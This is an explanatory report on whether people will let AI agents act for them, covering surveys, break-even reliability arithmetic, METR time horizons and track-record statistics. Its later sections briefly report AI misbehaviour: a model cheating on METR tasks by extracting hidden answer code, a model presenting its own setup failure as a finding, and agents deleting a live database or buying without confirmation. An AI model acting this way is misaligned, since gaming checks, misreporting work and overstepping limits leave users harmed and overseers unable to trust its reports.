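| Thinking the task needs collaboration with the AI | +0.012 | -0.028 to 0.051 |
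| Privacy concern | +0.003 | -0.036 to 0.043 |

Trust is the most important factor here too. The second factor is less informative than its size suggests, because people who want the AI to lead nearly always want it to do more. A person's general attitude toward AI made no detectable difference once the model included their trust in the agent for the particular task. That fits Lee and See's advice to attach trust to a function rather than a whole system.

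Privacy concern did not predict preference after adjustment, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a sizable effect of privacy apart from trust and the other factors. People did worry about privacy, most of all in mental health and personal finance (3.32 out of 5 in each), and that worry could still reduce delegation a great deal by lowering trust in the agent. The model would not count this as an effect of privacy, because it compares people who trust the agent equally.

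Wheeler and colleagues recruited some participants through their own contacts and the rest through Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers. The participants were unusually comfortable with AI. All of them had used it before, 62% had a positive attitude toward it, and 54% used language models at least daily, compared with 16% near-daily use in the Annenberg survey. The average ratings are therefore probably too high for the general public. The order of the areas may be more reliable, but fewer than 60 ratings per scenario are too few to rank individual tasks reliably. Participants were also imagining the agents rather than using them.

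Participants who wanted any automation described in their own words how the AI should work. Of 2,156 usable descriptions, 66% asked for help or advice, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result, and many asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favor "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does the work and a human keeps control of important decisions. One person, for example, wanted an agent that finds appointment times but asks before confirming. But only 9% of the descriptions explicitly kept approval or a final say for the human. Others may want this control without thinking to mention it, so the conclusion needs support from surveys that asked about it directly.

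### Acting without approval

YouGov asked 1,287 American adults in December 2025 what they would never trust AI to do, even in principle. The most common answer, chosen by 68%, was acting on their behalf unless they reviewed each action. In a separate poll that week, 18% trusted AI at least somewhat to make decisions or take actions, and 53% did not. More people, 31%, trusted it to give information or recommendations.

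These answers are much more cautious than those Wheeler and colleagues collected, where 15% of evaluations gave the AI the entire task and another 26% gave it "a lot". The difference in samples explains some of this. The wording of the questions also matters, because someone asked about AI acting on their behalf in general may picture a serious harm, such as an emptied bank account, while someone asked about a packing list thinks only of that task.

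Survey results on shopping vary even more. The consulting company Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries from January 7 to 22, 2026, according to Chain Store Age's *Accenture*. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), Accenture's report on the results, found that 9% would let an agent start and complete purchases by itself within set limits. On another question, 32% were willing to let it choose a product if they could approve the choice before paying. Yet the marketing agency Croud (2026) reported that 69% of American consumers and 56% of British consumers were open to AI buying for them without explicit approval in at least one category of product.

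The payments company Adyen found that 51% of American consumers would let AI handle the whole shopping process, including the final purchase, once they had set their preferences (Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Commerce Report* (2026)). But in a survey by Gartner (2026), a business research and advisory company, no more than 11% of Americans would let AI make the purchase decision in any of several lower-stakes categories.

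| Survey | What people would let AI do | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croud | Buy without explicit approval in at least one category | About 2,000 in the US | 69% |
| Crowdfund Insider, on Adyen | Handle everything, including the purchase, once preferences are set | US consumers | 51% |
| Wright and colleagues | Choose within limits, with approval before payment | 25,590 in 16 countries | 32% |
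| Gartner | Make the purchase decision, in the most accepted category | 322 in the US | 11% |
| Wright and colleagues | Start and complete purchases within limits | 25,590 in 16 countries | 9% |

Croud's figure is higher because it counts anyone who would accept AI purchases "in at least one category". If 11% of people would accept them in each of ten categories, and accepting one category had no bearing on accepting another, 31% would refuse all ten (0.89^10) and 69% would accept at least one. The match with Croud's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that a survey can report a large majority even when each category has only 11% support.

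However, counting categories can't explain the whole gap. On the same assumptions, only about 9% of people would accept AI purchases in three or more categories, but ConsumerAffairs reports that half of Croud's respondents did. Croud's respondents must also have been more willing than Gartner's to accept AI purchases in each category.

The surveys also described different amounts of authority. Wright and colleagues asked about an agent that decides both what to buy and when, such as one that takes over the weekly grocery shopping. Buying without approval can involve much less authority. ConsumerAffairs describes an Amazon feature that automatically buys an item if its price falls to a level the customer has chosen, and then gives the customer 24 hours to cancel. Someone happy to use that feature could truthfully answer yes to Croud's question and no to Accenture's.

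Most of the sponsors gain if businesses believe that shoppers are ready for AI agents. Croud sells services that make brands more visible in AI recommendations, Adyen processes payments, and Accenture advises companies on adopting the technology. ConsumerAffairs notes that Croud's press release gave neither detailed dates nor a margin of error. The sponsors' interest may have influenced which findings they put first as much as what they measured. Accenture's report opens with the finding that 74% would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, although only 9% would let one shop autonomously. Gartner had less reason to exaggerate demand, but sampling error alone could move its 11% figure by about 3 points in either direction.

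Reported behavior is closer to the low figures. EY, a consulting and accounting company, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, and 10% said they had used AI agents to buy products for them (CXM's *Consumers Are Already Letting AI Make Decisions for Them, EY Finds*). Over the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted without human involvement, compared with 24% in a group of high-use markets that includes India and China. These figures could underestimate willingness because some people who would like to delegate purchases may not have had a service that allows it.

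Together, these surveys suggest that about one person in ten would let an agent handle part of their shopping unsupervised. Perhaps half would accept an automatic purchase if it were cheap, routine and subject to rules they had set.

Many people would let an agent help them shop but not pay. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* reports that 56% of online shoppers would let an agent search for and compare products, but fewer than 40% would give it access to their saved details. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that consumers accept some autonomy, but not for payments.

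The type of purchase matters less than which step people hand to the agent. Wright and colleagues found that 12.5% would let an agent buy recurring services such as insurance, phone contracts and utilities on its own, compared with 7% for hotels and flights. Even in the most accepted category, which includes household electricity, seven in eight people would not leave the purchase to an agent. Travel came last in this survey but first in Wheeler and colleagues' ranking, probably because Wright's survey asked about buying a flight and Wheeler's mostly asked about planning a trip.

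### What people do when they can delegate

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded people's actual choices, whereas surveys record what people expect they would do. The researchers had 73 undergraduates complete 16 tasks in software for managing a website, such as finding a post and deleting it. One group of 25 could either click through the pages or ask an AI assistant to do the work. Another 25 had the same choice, but the researchers told them to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The remaining 23 had no assistant.

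Students showed no sign of using the assistant less for actions that could destroy data, although the researchers had expected them to. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, 0.39 per reading task and 0.25 per task that changed a record, and these differences could be due to chance. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in use. Some used the assistant for many tasks and others hardly ever, even in the group told to rely on it. The assistant did not save significant time, though students told to rely on it clicked about 40% less than those without an assistant.

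This is good evidence that people differ widely in their readiness to delegate, but weak evidence that they ignore risk. The posts and users existed only for the experiment, so deleting the wrong one would have had no consequences for the students. Message counts also don't show whether a request was careful or careless. Lubars and Tan found no clear effect of risk either, but their participants had nothing at stake.

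Pochampally and colleagues found apparently opposite results: their students objected to the agent sending an email without asking. They trusted it most, at 3.95 out of 5, when it only recommended an internship. Eight were surprised that it had saved a schedule as a file without telling them, although the schedule was useful. Afterward, 18 of the 20 called the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none refused to use it again. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven for many everyday tasks.

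The two studies' results may differ because an email reaches another person, while a deleted test record affects nobody. The studies also measured different things. Pochampally and colleagues told their students to use the agent for every task and then asked how they felt about it, so their study measured regret rather than which tasks the students would have chosen to delegate.

A larger experiment, reported in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested when an agent should ask for approval. The researchers recruited 450 Americans, who typed in real personal information, including things they wanted to keep from colleagues or relatives. An agent then took each person's place in a written discussion with two simulated colleagues or relatives. One-third had to approve every message, one-third approved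 only messages that a second AI model had flagged as sensitive, and one-third could only watch. The researchers also varied whether the agent could see all of a person's information, only the parts they were willing to share, or none.

People who approved only flagged messages trusted the agent more than those who approved everything (by 0.49 points) and worried less about privacy (by 0.79 points). They also felt more in control, despite having less. People who could only watch did not differ significantly from those who approved everything. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval are tiring and shift responsibility onto the user. But limiting approval to flagged messages did not significantly raise people's overall willingness to use the agent.

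Participants who approved only flagged messages were also the most likely to notice when the agent had revealed something sensitive. In that group 68% noticed, compared with 62% of those who approved everything and 58% of those who could only watch. With at most 150 people in each group, the six-point difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The agent was also working in a simulated chat, so no real recipients read the messages.

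This experiment helps explain why privacy concern had no effect in Wheeler and colleagues' model. When Zhang and colleagues kept sensitive information from the agent, privacy concern fell by 1.39 points, trust rose by 0.88 and willingness to use the agent rose by 1.10. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so the agent's access to the information and its use of it must have caused the differences. A company that mishandles data could therefore make people less willing to delegate, even if few of them name privacy as their reason.

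### Which reasons evidence could change

One person may refuse to let an agent manage their budget because they expect mistakes, and another because they like to go through the figures themselves every month. A good enough record of accuracy should change the first person's mind but not the second's. Only the first person's refusal can be a case of under-trust, since the second may have an accurate view of the agent and still not want to use it.

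Nobody has measured well how many people belong to each group. Wheeler and colleagues gave participants who wanted little or no automation a list of reasons to choose from, including serious consequences of a mistake, use of personal data, a need for human judgment and enjoyment of the task. But they do not report how often people chose each one. Their main question asked people to suppose that the AI could do the task completely, and in 16% of evaluations, people still wanted it to do none of the task. This hints at how people divide between the groups, but some of them probably never accepted the supposition, since trust in the agent predicted the answers so strongly.

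Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the reluctance is due to trust. Average trust in the agent was 3.32 for travel and 2.49 for mental health. Multiplying this difference of 0.83 by the coefficient for trust, 0.473, gives 0.39 points. The actual gap in preference between the two areas was 0.89 points. If trust causes willingness to delegate, raising trust for mental health to the level for travel would therefore close less than half the gap, and other factors would account for the rest.

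Evidence should affect fear of error more than people's other reasons for not delegating, and that fear has some basis in experience. In another Gartner survey, 54% of people who had used AI while shopping said they had to double-check all the information it gave them. Good experience might reduce the fear. In the Accenture survey, 31% said that trying an agent on cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous ones. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of that task automated, but they may have tried AI because they were already keen. Dizon and colleagues suspect that the large differences between students in their study reflect a general readiness to trust machines. If so, some people will accept the same statistics much more readily than others.

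Other fears depend on the terms of using the agent as well as on its error rate. According to Forrester, consumers want spending limits, a chance to approve purchases and protection when something goes wrong, but they are not confident that anyone would protect them. A person with these worries might delegate to an imperfect agent that came with a refund but refuse a more accurate one without it.

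Better evidence won't stop people from wanting to do some things themselves. Most parents would still want to read bedtime stories to their children, however well an AI could read them. In the Accenture survey, four in ten people wanted to stay involved in some part of shopping because they enjoyed it or felt attached to a brand. One participant from Hong Kong was happy to let an agent buy detergent and rice but wanted to choose the hotel room personally. Wheeler and colleagues found that worry about a less fulfilling life had a fairly small effect on average, but the 45 tasks they averaged may include a few that people would never give up.

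Evidence of an AI's accuracy also does little to change the belief that a human should decide. This belief may partly explain why about half of Americans want no AI involved in hiring or loan decisions. But people who hold it often doubt the AI's ability as well. Lubars and Tan's participants were very unwilling to delegate jury duty (1.4 on the four-step scale) and rated the AI's ability to do it at 1.2 out of 5. To find out whether people would still object if they didn't doubt the AI's ability, a survey would have to ask them to imagine an AI that judges as well as a jury.

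People can want to approve each action for either kind of reason. The student in Pochampally and colleagues' study who had told the agent to send the email wanted to review it because there might have been something to add or leave out. Even when an agent writes an excellent email, its user might think of a change on reading the draft. A long run of good emails might ease that worry for some users, but others would still want to read everything sent under their name. None of these studies followed people long enough to find out how many would stop checking.

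## How reliable an agent must be before handing over a task pays

How often an agent must succeed before someone should let it act alone depends mainly on how much harm a failure would do. An 80% success rate may be enough for booking a restaurant table, but even 99% may be too low for renewing health insurance. Current agents seem reliable enough for many errands where a mistake would do little harm. Tasks where a mistake would do serious harm require success rates so high that researchers have mostly not tried to measure them.

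### The break-even rule

Suppose that an agent's success at a task is worth *b* dollars to its user, mostly in time saved, and that a failure costs *L* dollars, including the time spent clearing it up. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the user gains *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average by delegating. Delegating without supervision pays when this is above zero, which means when

*p* > *L* / (*b* + *L*).

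Suppose delegating an errand saves $10 worth of time. If a failure costs $20, such as a late fee on a bill, the agent has to succeed more than 67% of the time for delegation to pay. If a failure costs $500, such as a non-refundable flight booked for the wrong date, the threshold is 98%. At $50,000, it is 99.98%, or about one failure in 5,000 tasks.

By the same formula, the largest loss a user should risk with a given agent is *bp*/(1 − *p*). For a $10 errand, that is $90 with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, $990 at 99% and $9,990 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate lets the user risk roughly ten times as much.

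Estimating *L* requires accounting for the many mistakes that do no harm. A missed insurance premium leads to a $50,000 hospital bill only if someone in the household falls ill before anyone notices the mistake. If that happens after one missed premium in a hundred, the average loss is $500 and the threshold drops to 98%. But the rule treats a 1% chance of losing $50,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $500, so a family should demand a more reliable agent if the larger bill would bankrupt them.

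The rule also assumes that the user would do the task perfectly. If the user would make the same mistake with probability *q*, the threshold becomes (1 − *q*)*L*/(*b* + *L*). For someone who books the wrong date 2% of the time, the threshold for the $500 flight falls from 98% to 96%. An agent that saves time can therefore be worth using even if it makes more mistakes than its user.

### When a review is worth its cost

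The user can also check the agent's work before it takes effect. A review that costs *c* and catches a share *d* of errors prevents an average loss of (1 − *p*)*dL*, so it is better than letting the agent act alone when that amount exceeds *c*. If checking the $500 flight takes $3 worth of time and catches 80% of errors, review is the better choice as long as the agent succeeds less than 99.25% of the time.

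Delegating with a review must also be better than doing the task oneself. If a caught error causes no loss beyond the review, this requires *p* to exceed (*c* + (1 − *d*)*L*)/(*b* + (1 − *d*)*L*), which is 93.6% for the flight. The user should book the flight personally if the agent's success rate is below 93.6%, delegate and check if it is between 93.6% and 99.25%, and let the agent act alone if it is higher. The table gives these thresholds for all three losses, with the other numbers unchanged.

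| Cost of a failure | Delegating with review beats doing it oneself above | Acting alone beats doing it oneself above | Acting alone beats review above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | 67% | 81% |
| $500 | 93.6% | 98.0% | 99.25% |
| $50,000 | 99.93% | 99.98% | 99.99% |

Review makes even a mediocre agent worth using for errands where little money is at stake, but it hardly helps when an error would lose $50,000, because a reviewer who misses one error in five leaves an average loss of $10,000 per error. A reviewer who caught 99.9% of errors would lower the reliability the agent needs from 99.93% to 88%.

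The thresholds therefore depend heavily on what share of errors people catch, and 80% is only an assumption. If reviewers caught only 62%, the share of people who noticed a leak while approving every message in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, delegating the flight with review would be worthwhile only if the agent were more than 96.5% reliable. Reviewing may also get harder as models improve. Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. They are presumably harder to spot too.

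A second AI model could do the checking for much less than $3. Gu proposes adding one as an auditor for types of task on which people often judge two models' answers to be equally good, which Gu takes as a sign that the task is ambiguous. But two models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes, and *d* would then be low in the cases where a check is needed.

### Errors over many steps

An agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task only 61% of the time (0.99^50), if the steps are independent and one error ruins the result. To complete the whole task 98% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.96% of the time.

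Agents do better than this when they notice and repair their own errors. If the agent in this example repaired half of its errors, it would complete the task 78% of the time, and if it repaired 90% of them, it would do so 95% of the time. But an agent can only repair a step it can still undo. It can correct a wrong sum before making a payment but may not be able to recall the transfer afterwards, so a check just before the payment is more useful than one just after it.

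In practice, one early mistake, such as opening the wrong invoice, can also spoil several later steps, so errors cluster instead of occurring independently. For the same average error rate per step, clustering leaves more tasks free of errors, so the agent completes more than 61% of tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to a short task that the agent repeats. A household with four bills a month makes 48 payments a year. If the agent has a 99% chance of making each payment correctly, the household has a 62% chance of getting through the year without a mistake. Correcting later payments does not recover one that has already gone to the wrong account.

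### Time horizons and higher success rates

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. Human time serves as a measure of difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

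By the break-even rule, an agent that succeeds half the time is worth using unsupervised only if the loss from a failure is smaller than the gain from a success. Programming often meets that condition because a programmer can run automatic tests, throw away a failed attempt and try again. A failure may then cost a few dollars, whereas someone whose agent has paid the wrong account can't undo the payment by starting over.

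METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Even an 80% success rate is too low for a $10 errand if a failure costs more than $40.

No one has published a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

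METR assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task's length doubles. Extending GPT-5's curve on that assumption gives a rough 98% horizon of just over a minute. A model with a 27-hour horizon and a curve of the same shape would have a 98% horizon of about 14 minutes and a 99.98% horizon of about three seconds.

These numbers are too uncertain to take literally. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzes results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a constant factor, and finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. The 14-minute estimate falls within that range, where task length barely predicts whether a model will succeed. The calculation still supports the general point that a model with a long 50% horizon can have a very short one at the success rates that expensive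 tasks require.

The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the evidence that agents are improving fast is much stronger than the evidence for any one model's horizon.

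Agents do worse on ordinary work than on METR's self-contained tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the two companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam set out to show that popular forecasts are too optimistic, and he used an extrapolation because METR had not measured the same models directly. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large for the method alone to explain, and Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

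Automatic scoring can also count cheating as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Work that only looks finished is worse for a user than an open failure, because the user discovers the problem later or not at all.

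### Tests on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work and graded the results by hand. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

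*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

These percentages are shares of criteria met, not values of *p*. If only finished work counts, a model that meets 82% of the criteria on every task but never meets all of them has a success rate of zero under the break-even rule. Its drafts may still save an employee hours, but the calculation then has to include the time the employee spends evaluating and correcting them. The tasks are also demanding professional work, and an agent that can't plan a research project may still be able to renew a library book.

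The kind of error an agent makes matters as much as its score. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone reading the summary would have been unlikely to catch this without looking at the setup. In the November test, Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans, so there is reason to be careful about letting a model review its own work.

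Epoch dropped one task from the October test because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate would be poor for payments, but a bad chart does little harm if someone looks at it before publication.

### Repeated runs, reworded requests and self-assessment

Users can't tell from an agent's average success rate across tasks whether it will succeed every time at a particular task. METR found that on tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A METR employee reports in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. If users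 knew which four these were, they could safely delegate them and either do the others themselves or check the agent's results.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general assistant tasks involving browsing and handling files, and on 26 airline customer service tasks involving refunds, booking changes and cancellations. Each model attempted each task five times.

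Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent can be perfectly consistent without ever succeeding. No model had high consistency overall, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

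They also had another model reword each request in five ways. An agent should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike, but many models succeeded at one wording of a task and failed at another. Most of the models coped better with tool failures, which the researchers introduced at random 20% of the time, than with rewording. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that people also add irrelevant details and correct themselves halfway through a request, and that an agent can handle a failed connection well but still fail on a paraphrase. A user who has seen an agent carry out one carefully worded instruction therefore has only limited evidence about how it will handle the next.

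The researchers asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task, to find out whether agents can tell when they have failed. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their reported confidence is closer to how often they are right. But an agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated and gives its user no help in deciding what to check. Confidence helps with that only if it is higher on successes than on failures. Newer models were generally better at this on the airline tasks, but they did not noticeably improve on the general tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

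This ability saves money because the user can review only the doubtful cases. Suppose an agent makes two errors in 100 tasks and flags ten of the tasks for the user to check. As before, each error loses $500 and each review costs $3.

| What the user checks | Cost of reviews | Expected loss from missed errors | Total per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Everything | $300 | $200 | $500 |
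| Ten flagged tasks, containing 80% of the errors | $30 | $360 | $390 |
| Ten flagged tasks, chosen no better than at random | $30 | $920 | $950 |

When the flags are good, the user does a tenth of the checking and ends up better off than someone who checks everything. The user gains almost nothing from random flags but may feel protected by them.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress brought only small improvements in reliability. METR's 80% horizons have grown fast, but the two groups measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues designed their scores to be independent of accuracy, so an agent can become right far more often without scoring much higher for consistency. Under the break-even rule, that agent has become much more useful. Consistency and self-assessment still matter because they determine how well a user can predict which tasks will go wrong.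 The newest models in the test date from mid-2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

### Payments, bookings and health administration

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 72.6% of OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test with tasks closer to everyday errands, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. For an errand worth $10, this improvement raises the largest loss a user should risk without supervision from $19 to $26. Simple errands are probably easier than the test, so the limit for them may be considerably higher. OpenAI also shows the model making an appointment at a motor vehicle office, looking for a pediatrician and filling in a tax return, but one successful example of each is not enough to establish a success rate.

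The airline tasks in Rabanser and colleagues' study are better evidence about how agents handle money. Every model's most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. The most recent models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. However, these agents worked for a simulated airline and had access to its booking system. A customer's agent has to navigate websites designed for people, but it can also ask the customer what they meant.

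Neither test covers health administration, where the cost of an error varies enormously. If an agent books a check-up on the wrong day, the clinic's reminder will probably reveal the mistake, and the patient will pay a small fee at most. If it misses the deadline to appeal an insurer's refusal to pay for an operation, the patient could lose tens of thousands of dollars, and the insurer has no reason to send a reminder. A single success rate for health administration would therefore do little to help someone decide which of these tasks to delegate.

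Comparisons with human error would help, but good figures are hard to find for ordinary errands, though some exist for software. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization. People fail at METR's tasks too, and ErnestScribbler calculated that counting their failed attempts would raise the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. People still do better on work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

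Even the answer keys contain human errors. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because other researchers had found mistakes or ambiguities in the other 24. The models' accuracy was significantly higher on the corrected set. If even one task in a hundred has a wrong answer, a test can't distinguish an agent that is 99% reliable from one that is 99.9% reliable.

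### Rare large losses

An average success rate gives a $20 failure the same weight as a $50,000 one. Suppose one agent fails at 2% of errands, and each failure costs $20. Another fails at only 0.5%, but one in ten of its failures costs $50,000 and the rest cost $20. If each success gains the user $10, the first agent earns an average of $9.40 per errand, while the second loses about $15 despite its better success rate.

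If an expensive failure happens once in 2,000 errands, a user has a 78% chance of completing 500 errands without seeing it, and one household has far too little experience to prove that such a failure is rare. A limit on what the agent can spend or delete may therefore do more good than another improvement in its average accuracy, because it reduces the loss even if nobody knows how likely the failure is.

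Failures of this kind have already happened. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite being told not to, and OpenAI's earlier agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other measures would hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score probably still understates the difference between failures. It gives a severe violation four times the weight of a minor one, whereas the $50,000 failure in the example costs 2,500 times as much as the $20 one. US aviation regulators deal with this by setting a separate target for the worst outcome, of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

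## How much a track record can show

An agent that has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure could still be failing about once in every 333 tasks. A track record, meaning a count of failures out of the tasks attempted under known conditions, gives an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, and that limit falls only as the number of tasks grows. One household can learn enough from its own experience to delegate low-stakes errands. For tasks that need a success rate of 99.99%, the evidence has to be pooled from many users. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published a record on that scale, but no AI developer seems to have done so for its agents.

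### The rule of three

If an agent completes *n* tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the agent fails with the same probability *p* on each task and that one failure does not make another more likely. The chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

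Every failure makes the same claim harder to support. The table shows how many tasks an agent must complete to support two claims, and how long that would take a person who delegates ten tasks a week.

| Failures so far | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1 in 50 | Time | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 15 weeks | 30,000 | 58 years |
| 1 | 240 | 24 weeks | 47,000 | 91 years |
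| 2 | 315 | 32 weeks | 63,000 | 121 years |
| 5 | 525 | 1 year | 105,000 | 202 years |

A $10 errand on which a failure costs $500 breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 50. A user could check an agent against that rate with 150 tasks over fifteen weeks, provided those tasks resemble the one they want to delegate. Restaurant bookings, for example, would not show how reliably the agent books flights. No single user can check a rate of 1 in 10,000, so people who want to delegate tasks with larger losses have to pool their experience.

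An agent also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of proving that it meets the standard. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

### Why very rare failures are beyond testing

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

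That is the best case, and some deaths would probably occur. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would then take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion, and showing that they are 5% safer would take 215 billion. Less serious events are more common, so they are easier to measure. For injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale, and recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

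Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already reached a similar conclusion about software in aircraft and nuclear plants. In their model, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure should assign a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) to it running for another *t* hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would need to have watched it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

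Other evidence, such as a simple design or a developer's good history, can raise confidence further, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it could not make up for a gap this large. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours without failure and then claims even odds that it will run for a million must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because testers find the common faults first. In one military-style control system, testing until the 130th failure took almost 12 times as long as testing until the 40th, but the expected time to the next failure was less than four times as long. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't assume that a repair leaves a program at least as reliable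 as before.

The more practical response is to avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which designers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant had to be safer than that, it needed separate protection. A spending cap that the bank enforces similarly protects an agent's customer, who then needs evidence only about smaller losses.

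### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's published figures. They had about 182 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the about 1,023 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

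The crash counts come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo includes crashes that were not its car's fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then raises the number of human injury crashes, because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Anyone can download the data and redo the calculation.

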